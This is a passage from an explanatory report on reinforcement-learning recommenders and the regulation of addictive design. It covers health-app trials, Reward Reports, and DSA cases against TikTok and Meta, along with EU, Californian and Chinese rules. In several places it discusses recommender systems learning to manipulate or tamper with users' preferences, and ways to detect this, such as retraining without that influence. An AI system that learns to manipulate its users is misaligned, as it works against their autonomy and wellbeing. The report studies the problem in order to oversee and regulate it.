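| Circumstance | People with a strong pattern | Could chance explain the number? |
|---|---|---|
| How much the person's steps at that time of day had varied over the past week | 39 of 60 | Unlikely, as no rerun had as many |
| Whether the person was at home or work, or elsewhere | 7 of 12 | Unlikely, as no rerun had as many |
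| How much the person had used the app the day before | 4 of 43 | Yes |

The designers had expected app use to matter, and Ghosh and colleagues suggest that they reconsider how they measure it.

The test accounts only for error from the algorithm's randomness. It treats the participants as fixed, so it doesn't show that a new group would give the same results, and it assumes that a simple linear model describes how people respond. The test also doesn't measure how many extra steps people took because of the app, so even a convincing result shows only that the algorithm learned to tell situations apart. The researchers call their analysis exploratory.

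### What carries over to platforms

Trella and colleagues expect many of their monitoring ideas to transfer to online education, advertising and tests of user interfaces. Much of the rest of the design also seems portable. Facebook's notification system, for example, also subtracted a penalty for each message. Facebook could make that penalty rise with the number of messages a person has received that week, prepare a backup for breakdowns and record the probability of every choice, because none of these steps depends on what the messages are about.

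Platforms can stand a better chance than small trials of finding rare harms. If a design seriously harmed one user in 100, a trial with 79 participants would have a 45% chance of including nobody it harmed, while a test on a million users would include about 10,000 such people. Other practices would need to change with scale. If one in 1,000 of a platform's 100 million users exceeded a message limit each day, staff would have 100,000 cases a day to check, so the software would have to enforce the limit.

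The rerun method could also help to detect user tampering. Kasirzadeh and Evans's test for tampering also removes an effect and retrains the system. Running it many times would show how much of the difference between the policies trained with and without the effect could be chance. Retraining a large recommender many times would be expensive, but a company could start with a small system, such as one for notifications.

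However, these practices don't determine what the system is for. If Oralytics counted minutes spent in an app instead of seconds of brushing, the same cost formula would space out messages so that people didn't learn to ignore them, which might lead them to use the app for longer. The backup schedules would keep that system running through a breakdown, and the rerun method could confirm that it had learned when to interrupt people.

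In the health trials, the institutions around the algorithm help keep it directed at the participants' goal. Participants gave informed consent, and an ethics board reviewed each trial. Because Oralytics was publicly funded, its team had to register the design in advance, which makes it harder to change the algorithm quietly when results disappoint. Participation ended after 70 days. A platform has none of these safeguards by default, and its users may stay for years. It also can't choose its users as a trial can. Oralytics, for example, excluded children and people whose living situations were too erratic for consistent data collection.

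Health apps aren't entirely different from commercial ones, though. MiWaves aims to reduce cannabis use, but its reward was engagement with the app and its messages. Someone could read every message and use as much cannabis as before. Participants also reported their cannabis use, so the researchers can check whether engagement helped reduce it. Companies also take part in health research. UC Tech News' *Oral Health Recommender System, UCLA, wins UC Tech Larry L. Sautter Golden Award* describes a system that several of the Oralytics researchers developed with Procter & Gamble, which sells toothbrushes and toothpaste. The company's interest in regular brushing is largely compatible with the user's.

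The practices should therefore transfer best to products that people use for a specific purpose and whose success can be measured. A language app could copy much of Oralytics and check whether its reminders work by testing what learners remember a month later. The operator of a general feed has no agreed goal comparable to clean teeth, and would need to agree on one with its users before deciding how to value a message or video.

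## Documentation, audit and law

Commercial feeds lack the safeguards of a health trial, so outsiders who want to judge one depend on what the company chooses to document, what auditors check and what the law requires. Accountability here means a duty to state what a system optimises, show how that affects people and answer for the results. A company can meet only part of this duty, for example by publishing its reward function without measuring harm, or by measuring harm every week without disclosing the results.

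### Reward Reports

Engineers already have standard formats for describing a dataset or a trained model. In *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022) argue that these formats suit systems that stay the same after release. Because a reinforcement learner and its users keep changing, the paper proposes a document that the system's owners keep updating. It covers the system's purpose, the reward and the reasons for choosing it, the people affected and how they can object, the tests, and the known weaknesses. The owners also decide in advance what will trigger a review and log every important change.

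For an imaginary video feed, an abridged report might look like this:

| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Help adults find videos they are glad to have watched |
| Reward | Minutes watched, plus 6 times the predicted chance of a "worth my time" answer |
| Reason for the weight | In trials, weights below 5 favoured long videos that viewers rated poorly |
| Horizon | One session |
| Known weaknesses | Dissatisfied viewers answer fewer surveys; the reward ignores lost sleep |
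| Outcomes measured but not rewarded | Use between 1 and 5 a.m.; share of users who tried to cut down and failed |
| Launch rule | Of the versions that don't lower survey scores, keep the one with the most return visits |
| Review trigger | Night use 5% above that of the holdout group |
| Change log | 2 March: extended the horizon to one week. 20 April: night use 6% above the holdout group. 22 April: went back to one session |

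The rule for choosing which version to launch needs its own entry because it can favour changes in users that the training reward doesn't. In this example, someone who read only the reward would miss that return visits affect which version is launched. The change log also matters because it records that the company tried a longer horizon and that people stayed up later, which a reader couldn't tell from the cautious-looking current settings.

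Gilbert and colleagues wrote sample reports themselves, including ones for Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3 and the film recommender MovieLens. No large platform appears to have adopted the format for a live feed. The Oralytics team published much of the same information without using the format. Readers also have to trust the company that writes a report to be honest, unless someone with access to the system can check it.

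### What European law already requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives regulators some of that access. Its strictest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which the European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises directly. Five articles matter most for recommenders:

| Article | Duty | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | Platforms, except small ones, must explain the main parameters of their recommenders and why some count for more | A list of inputs such as "videos you watched" may reveal neither the reward nor the horizon |
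| 38 | Very large services must offer a version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling | The profiled version can remain the default |
| 34 | Very large services must assess systemic risks every year, including risks from recommender design | Each company rates its own risks |
| 35 | They must reduce those risks by reasonable, proportionate and effective means | The company makes the first choice of means |
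| 40 | They must give data to regulators and to approved researchers who study systemic risks | Researchers can't change the system to see what happens |

Article 34 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) covers serious harm to physical and mental well-being but doesn't mention addictive design. DSA Observatory's *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under DSA* (2026) points out that the law's preamble includes interface design that "may stimulate behavioural addictions" among the risks of such harm.

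Under Article 40, regulators can also make a company explain how its recommender works and how it tested it, so the Commission can find out what the reward is even if the public can't. Since October 2025, approved researchers have been able to request unpublished data, and the Commission's rules list the results of live tests as an example. Such results could show that one version of a feed kept people up later than another. But researchers couldn't use them to run Kasirzadeh and Evans's test for user tampering, which requires retraining the recommender without its influence on users.

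Very large services must also pay for an independent audit every year. The auditors check whether the company has met its duties under the DSA, so it can pass without anyone asking users whether their time on its feed was well spent.

The EU's AI Act has banned some forms of manipulation since February 2025. Article 5 covers AI systems that distort people's behaviour through subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, if this impairs their ability to make an informed decision and is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The distortion can be the objective of the technique or merely its effect. A separate clause covers systems that exploit someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation. In its guidelines, the Commission accepts that a system may pick up manipulative techniques by itself, for example because they score better in training on human feedback.

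The ban would still be hard to apply to a feed. The Act does not define manipulation (Petrie-Flom Center, 2025), and a regulator has to connect the technique to significant harm. Watching one more video at midnight does little damage, and although the Act's preamble allows for harms that build up over time, proving one would take a long experiment of the sort companies rarely publish.

Greene and colleagues argue that data protection law, especially the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), can't deal with many of the problems of reinforcement learning. The GDPR requires a company to specify why it collects personal data and to collect no more than it needs. Exploration makes both duties hard to meet, and a purpose like "personalising your feed" could cover almost any experiment. The GDPR's rule on automated decisions applies only to decisions with legal or similarly significant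 effects, such as the refusal of a loan. A single recommendation is unlikely to qualify, even if many recommendations together change what someone wants.

Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) argues in *Addictive Design and Digital Platforms* that addictive design may breach several GDPR principles, including fairness, purpose limitation and data minimisation. Regulators could use this argument to challenge how a company uses data to hold people's attention, but they would still have to prove a breach in each case.

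### Preliminary findings against TikTok and Meta

The Commission has begun to use the DSA against the design of feeds. In a preliminary finding, it explains why it thinks a company has broken the law. The company can then examine the evidence, reply and offer changes before the Commission decides whether to impose a fine of up to 6% of the company's worldwide annual turnover. The company can challenge a final decision in court. As of early December 2026, the three findings described here remain preliminary.

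On 6 February 2026 the Commission found that TikTok had not properly assessed or reduced the risks of infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and its highly personalised recommender. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the Commission was concerned that a constant supply of new videos could put people into "autopilot mode". The Commission wants TikTok to change the app's basic design, for example by disabling infinite scroll over time, adding effective breaks and adapting the recommender. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to contest them by every available means. The maximum fine would be about $11 billion if TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, reached the $186 billion in sales it reportedly hoped for in 2025.

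On 10 July 2026, the Commission made a similar finding against Meta over Facebook and Instagram. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU*, reports that the Commission told Meta to switch off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, and puts the maximum fine at about $12 billion. Meta can formally reply. Users could presumably turn the features back on, and changing the default would not by itself alter what the recommender optimises.

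The second TikTok finding, on 6 November 2026, concerns the recommender more directly. The European Commission's press release *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which the more someone interacts with a type of content, the more of it the feed recommends. This can harm people when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission considers TikTok's assessment of this risk and its measures against it inadequate.

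The loop described here can arise without user tampering, since a click predictor would also produce it by giving people more of what they already watch. Under the law, the Commission doesn't have to show that the system had an incentive to change users, which makes the Commission's task easier than that of researchers looking for learned manipulation.

TikTok had already acknowledged the problem in its 2025 risk report, where it used the term "Concentrated Content". *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) finds that the report gives little information about what people see after watching a first video. TikTok rated the broad category of "Online Engagement Risks" as a whole, at medium-high before its countermeasures and medium after them. The main countermeasure is a set of models that avoid recommending too many similar videos in a row, but TikTok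 did not disclose how much repetition it tolerates.

A more serious flaw in the supporting evidence is that TikTok cited its removal of videos that break its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. The number of removals can't show whether the anti-repetition models work, because those models deal with videos that don't break the rules. Isola also objects that TikTok measured its user controls by how many people adopted them, not by their effect.

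A better test would count how many videos on a topic each person sees. Suppose someone is recommended 200 videos a day, and 60 of them (30%) are about sadness. If the order were random, five in a row would occur only about once every three days, so a rule against runs of five would leave nearly all 60 in place. An auditor would need to know both the total and the longest run, and compare them with the same figures for a similar person whose anti-repetition models were switched off.

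In a different DSA case, the Commission reached a final decision in December 2025 and fined X €120 million over its paid verification marks, its register of advertisements and its failure to give researchers access to public data. The decision did not cover the design of X's recommender.

### Two proposals on addictive design

The Commission has also proposed two new laws. According to Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, they are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Neither binds anyone until the European Parliament and the member states' governments agree on a text. Galissaire (2026), in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*, explains the provisions for minors, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, describes the test for adults:

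| | KIDS Act, 17 September 2026 | Digital Fairness Act, 11 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it protects | Under-18s, and users whose age the provider hasn't established | Consumers of all ages |
| What counts as addictive | Design intended or likely to encourage compulsive or excessive use by minors | Features designed, or reasonably foreseen, to encourage compulsive use |
| Examples | Autoplay, endless feeds without meaningful breaks, notifications that pull minors back, rewards for posting | Autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, streaks, some interactions with AI |
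| Main duty | Don't design or run the service this way | Let users switch the features off |

Both tests cover effects that designers didn't intend, which is important for systems that learn. A policy rewarded for viewing time may keep a teenager awake even if no engineer planned it. Under the KIDS Act, the effect only has to be likely. Under the Digital Fairness Act, a company could argue that it didn't foresee what its system learned, though this argument becomes weaker as researchers publish more examples.

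The KIDS Act is best known for its age limits. Children under 15 could not open their own accounts on most social media, and those aged 13 or 14 could have only a restricted account that a parent sets up, with a limit of one hour a day. Its Article 10 goes further into how feeds work. As Rijo (2026) explains in *EU KIDS Act sets 6-month deadline to disable existing under-15 accounts*, a recommender for minors would have to:

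- avoid exploiting their vulnerability or attention
- include measures of quality, safety and mental health in its evaluation
- give "primary weight" to the preferences they state
- switch off, by default, recommendations driven by implicit engagement signals from their behaviour
- ignore personal data from outside the service
- avoid suggesting content that puts them at risk, including through repetition

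The distinction between stated preferences and implicit signals comes from the European Commission's non-binding 2025 guidelines on protecting minors. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, these are the first regulatory framework to make it. Members of the European Parliament wanted to go further and called for a ban on engagement-based recommendation for minors (*Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs*).

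Article 10 comes closest to regulating the reward itself, but its effect will depend on how regulators interpret two phrases, the first of which is "primary weight". Suppose a 16-year-old has switched implicit signals back on, and the app scores each video by expected minutes of viewing plus 2 points if it matches a stated interest. A matching video with 3 expected minutes scores 5, and a non-matching video with 6 expected minutes scores 6. The app would pick the second video, even though a stated interest has twice the weight of a minute. A regulator would have to look at which videos the system picks, because the weights alone don't show which preferences prevail.

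The other phrase, "implicit engagement signals", may cover only the data that a system uses to choose videos for one minor. If so, the company could still train the system on adults' viewing time. It could then ask teenagers what they like and show those who choose football the football videos that adults watch longest. The duty not to exploit a minor's attention might prevent this, but only if regulators apply it to training as well as to the choice of videos.

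Under the proposal, companies would have to prove that their services are safe by design, and large platforms would file audited compliance plans. A filled-in Reward Report would be a sensible basis for such a plan.

The Digital Fairness Act would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices. It would cover online shops, streaming services and games as well as social media. The test in consumer law is whether a practice distorts a person's commercial decisions, and continuing to use a service would count as such a decision, according to *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026). A regulator could then object to a feed whose design takes up an hour of people's evening, even if they buy nothing. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of turnover for some infringements, and the rules would apply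 only 12 months after the law enters into force, according to *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026).

The off switch would do less to change the learning objective, because turning off autoplay changes how the next video starts but not how the recommender picks it. A system rewarded for return visits might respond by favouring serials that end on a cliffhanger. Regulators may have other grounds to act against the recommender, since it could itself meet the test of encouraging compulsive use and the proposal also bans manipulative interfaces, but the KIDS Act is much more explicit.

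### Who should have to flip the switch

In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026), Domínguez de Olazábal of the campaign group European Digital Rights objects that the proposal leaves users to protect themselves from features that companies design and test to hold their attention. She expects companies to repeat what they did with cookie banners, when they turned a legal protection into a series of irritating choices and then blamed the law. The proposal does forbid interface designs that undermine its rules, which might prevent the worst of this. She also worries that companies accused of manipulation will defend themselves by saying that users can turn the features off.

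The Commission considered making companies disable such features by default for everyone. It rejected the idea partly because of concerns about disrupting business models and the consumer experience. Yet in its consultation, 58% of the respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted these features to be opt-in. Because the figure covers only those supporters, it is weak evidence of what the wider public wants.

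The concern about the consumer experience is partly justified, since many people like autoplay. But they could turn it on once, whereas under the proposal someone who struggles to stop has to find the switch and leave it off. The Commission's position is also hard to reconcile with its finding against Meta, where it asked for autoplay and infinite scroll to be off by default. Independent tests of user controls give little reason to expect that switches alone will be enough.

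Some academics would go further than a change of default. DSA Observatory's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a policy brief written before the proposal, calls for a ban on design that structurally subordinates users' autonomy to the provider's commercial interests, to address the cause rather than isolated symptoms. Such a ban could cover a reward based on viewing time, but it would be harder to enforce than a rule about autoplay because a regulator would have to show whose interests the reward serves.

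During the consultation, by contrast, Apple, Google, TikTok and others argued that existing EU law already deals with these harms, according to the European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*. The DSA cases partly support this, since the Commission is already pursuing autoplay without a new law. But the DSA's ban on manipulative interfaces applies only to online platforms and excludes practices that consumer or data protection law covers. A streaming service with no user posts would mostly fall outside it. Companies have a better case about overlap between laws. Galissaire warns that one feature could soon fall under the DSA, the KIDS Act, the AI Act and consumer law, with different authorities enforcing them.

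### The United States and China

The constitutional protection of free speech limits what American lawmakers can do. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's selection of posts under its own content standards as protected expression. It left open whether this protection covers an algorithm that responds only to users' behaviour, which fairly describes a feed that learns purely from engagement.

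California has gone furthest in restricting personalised feeds for children. Stanciuc (2026), in *California has banned personalised feeds for under-16s*, reports that a package signed on 10 September 2026 prohibits autoplay and feeds ranked by a user's own history and profile for under-16s. The DSA only requires very large services to offer an alternative to personalised feeds. Rijo (2026), in *California fines platforms up to $50,000 per child served addictive feeds*, adds that only the state can seek the penalties. At the maximum rate, penalties for 240,000 children would equal the $12 billion that Meta risks in Europe. The ban stops a system from adapting to an individual child, but a company could still find the videos that hold children longest on average and show those videos to everyone.

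Congress has moved more slowly. The House of Representatives passed its own, unrelated KIDS Act around the start of July 2026, but the bill needs Senate approval. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, McKinney (2026) argues in *The House Passed The KIDS Act—The Senate Should Reject It* that the package would control Americans' browsing and private messages. Some of the pressure comes from lawsuits, including those several states have filed against TikTok over allegedly addictive design. Stokel-Walker notes that the company settled another American case early in 2026. A settlement doesn't establish whether the design was unlawful.

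China has had binding rules on recommendation algorithms since March 2022. Providers must explain the basic principles and purpose of their algorithms, let users turn personalised recommendations off, and let them select or delete the labels the system has attached to them. Providers whose services can influence public opinion must also register their algorithms with the authorities. Article 8 forbids models that lead users, adults as well as children, into addiction or excessive spending. On paper, this limits what a policy may learn more directly than any EU law in force.

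The same rules require providers to promote "mainstream values", so companies must answer to the state as well as to users. The rules also haven't ended rewards for engagement and spending. In 2024, more than two years after they came into force, Kuaishou ran a live test of a system that was rewarded when viewers sent paid gifts.
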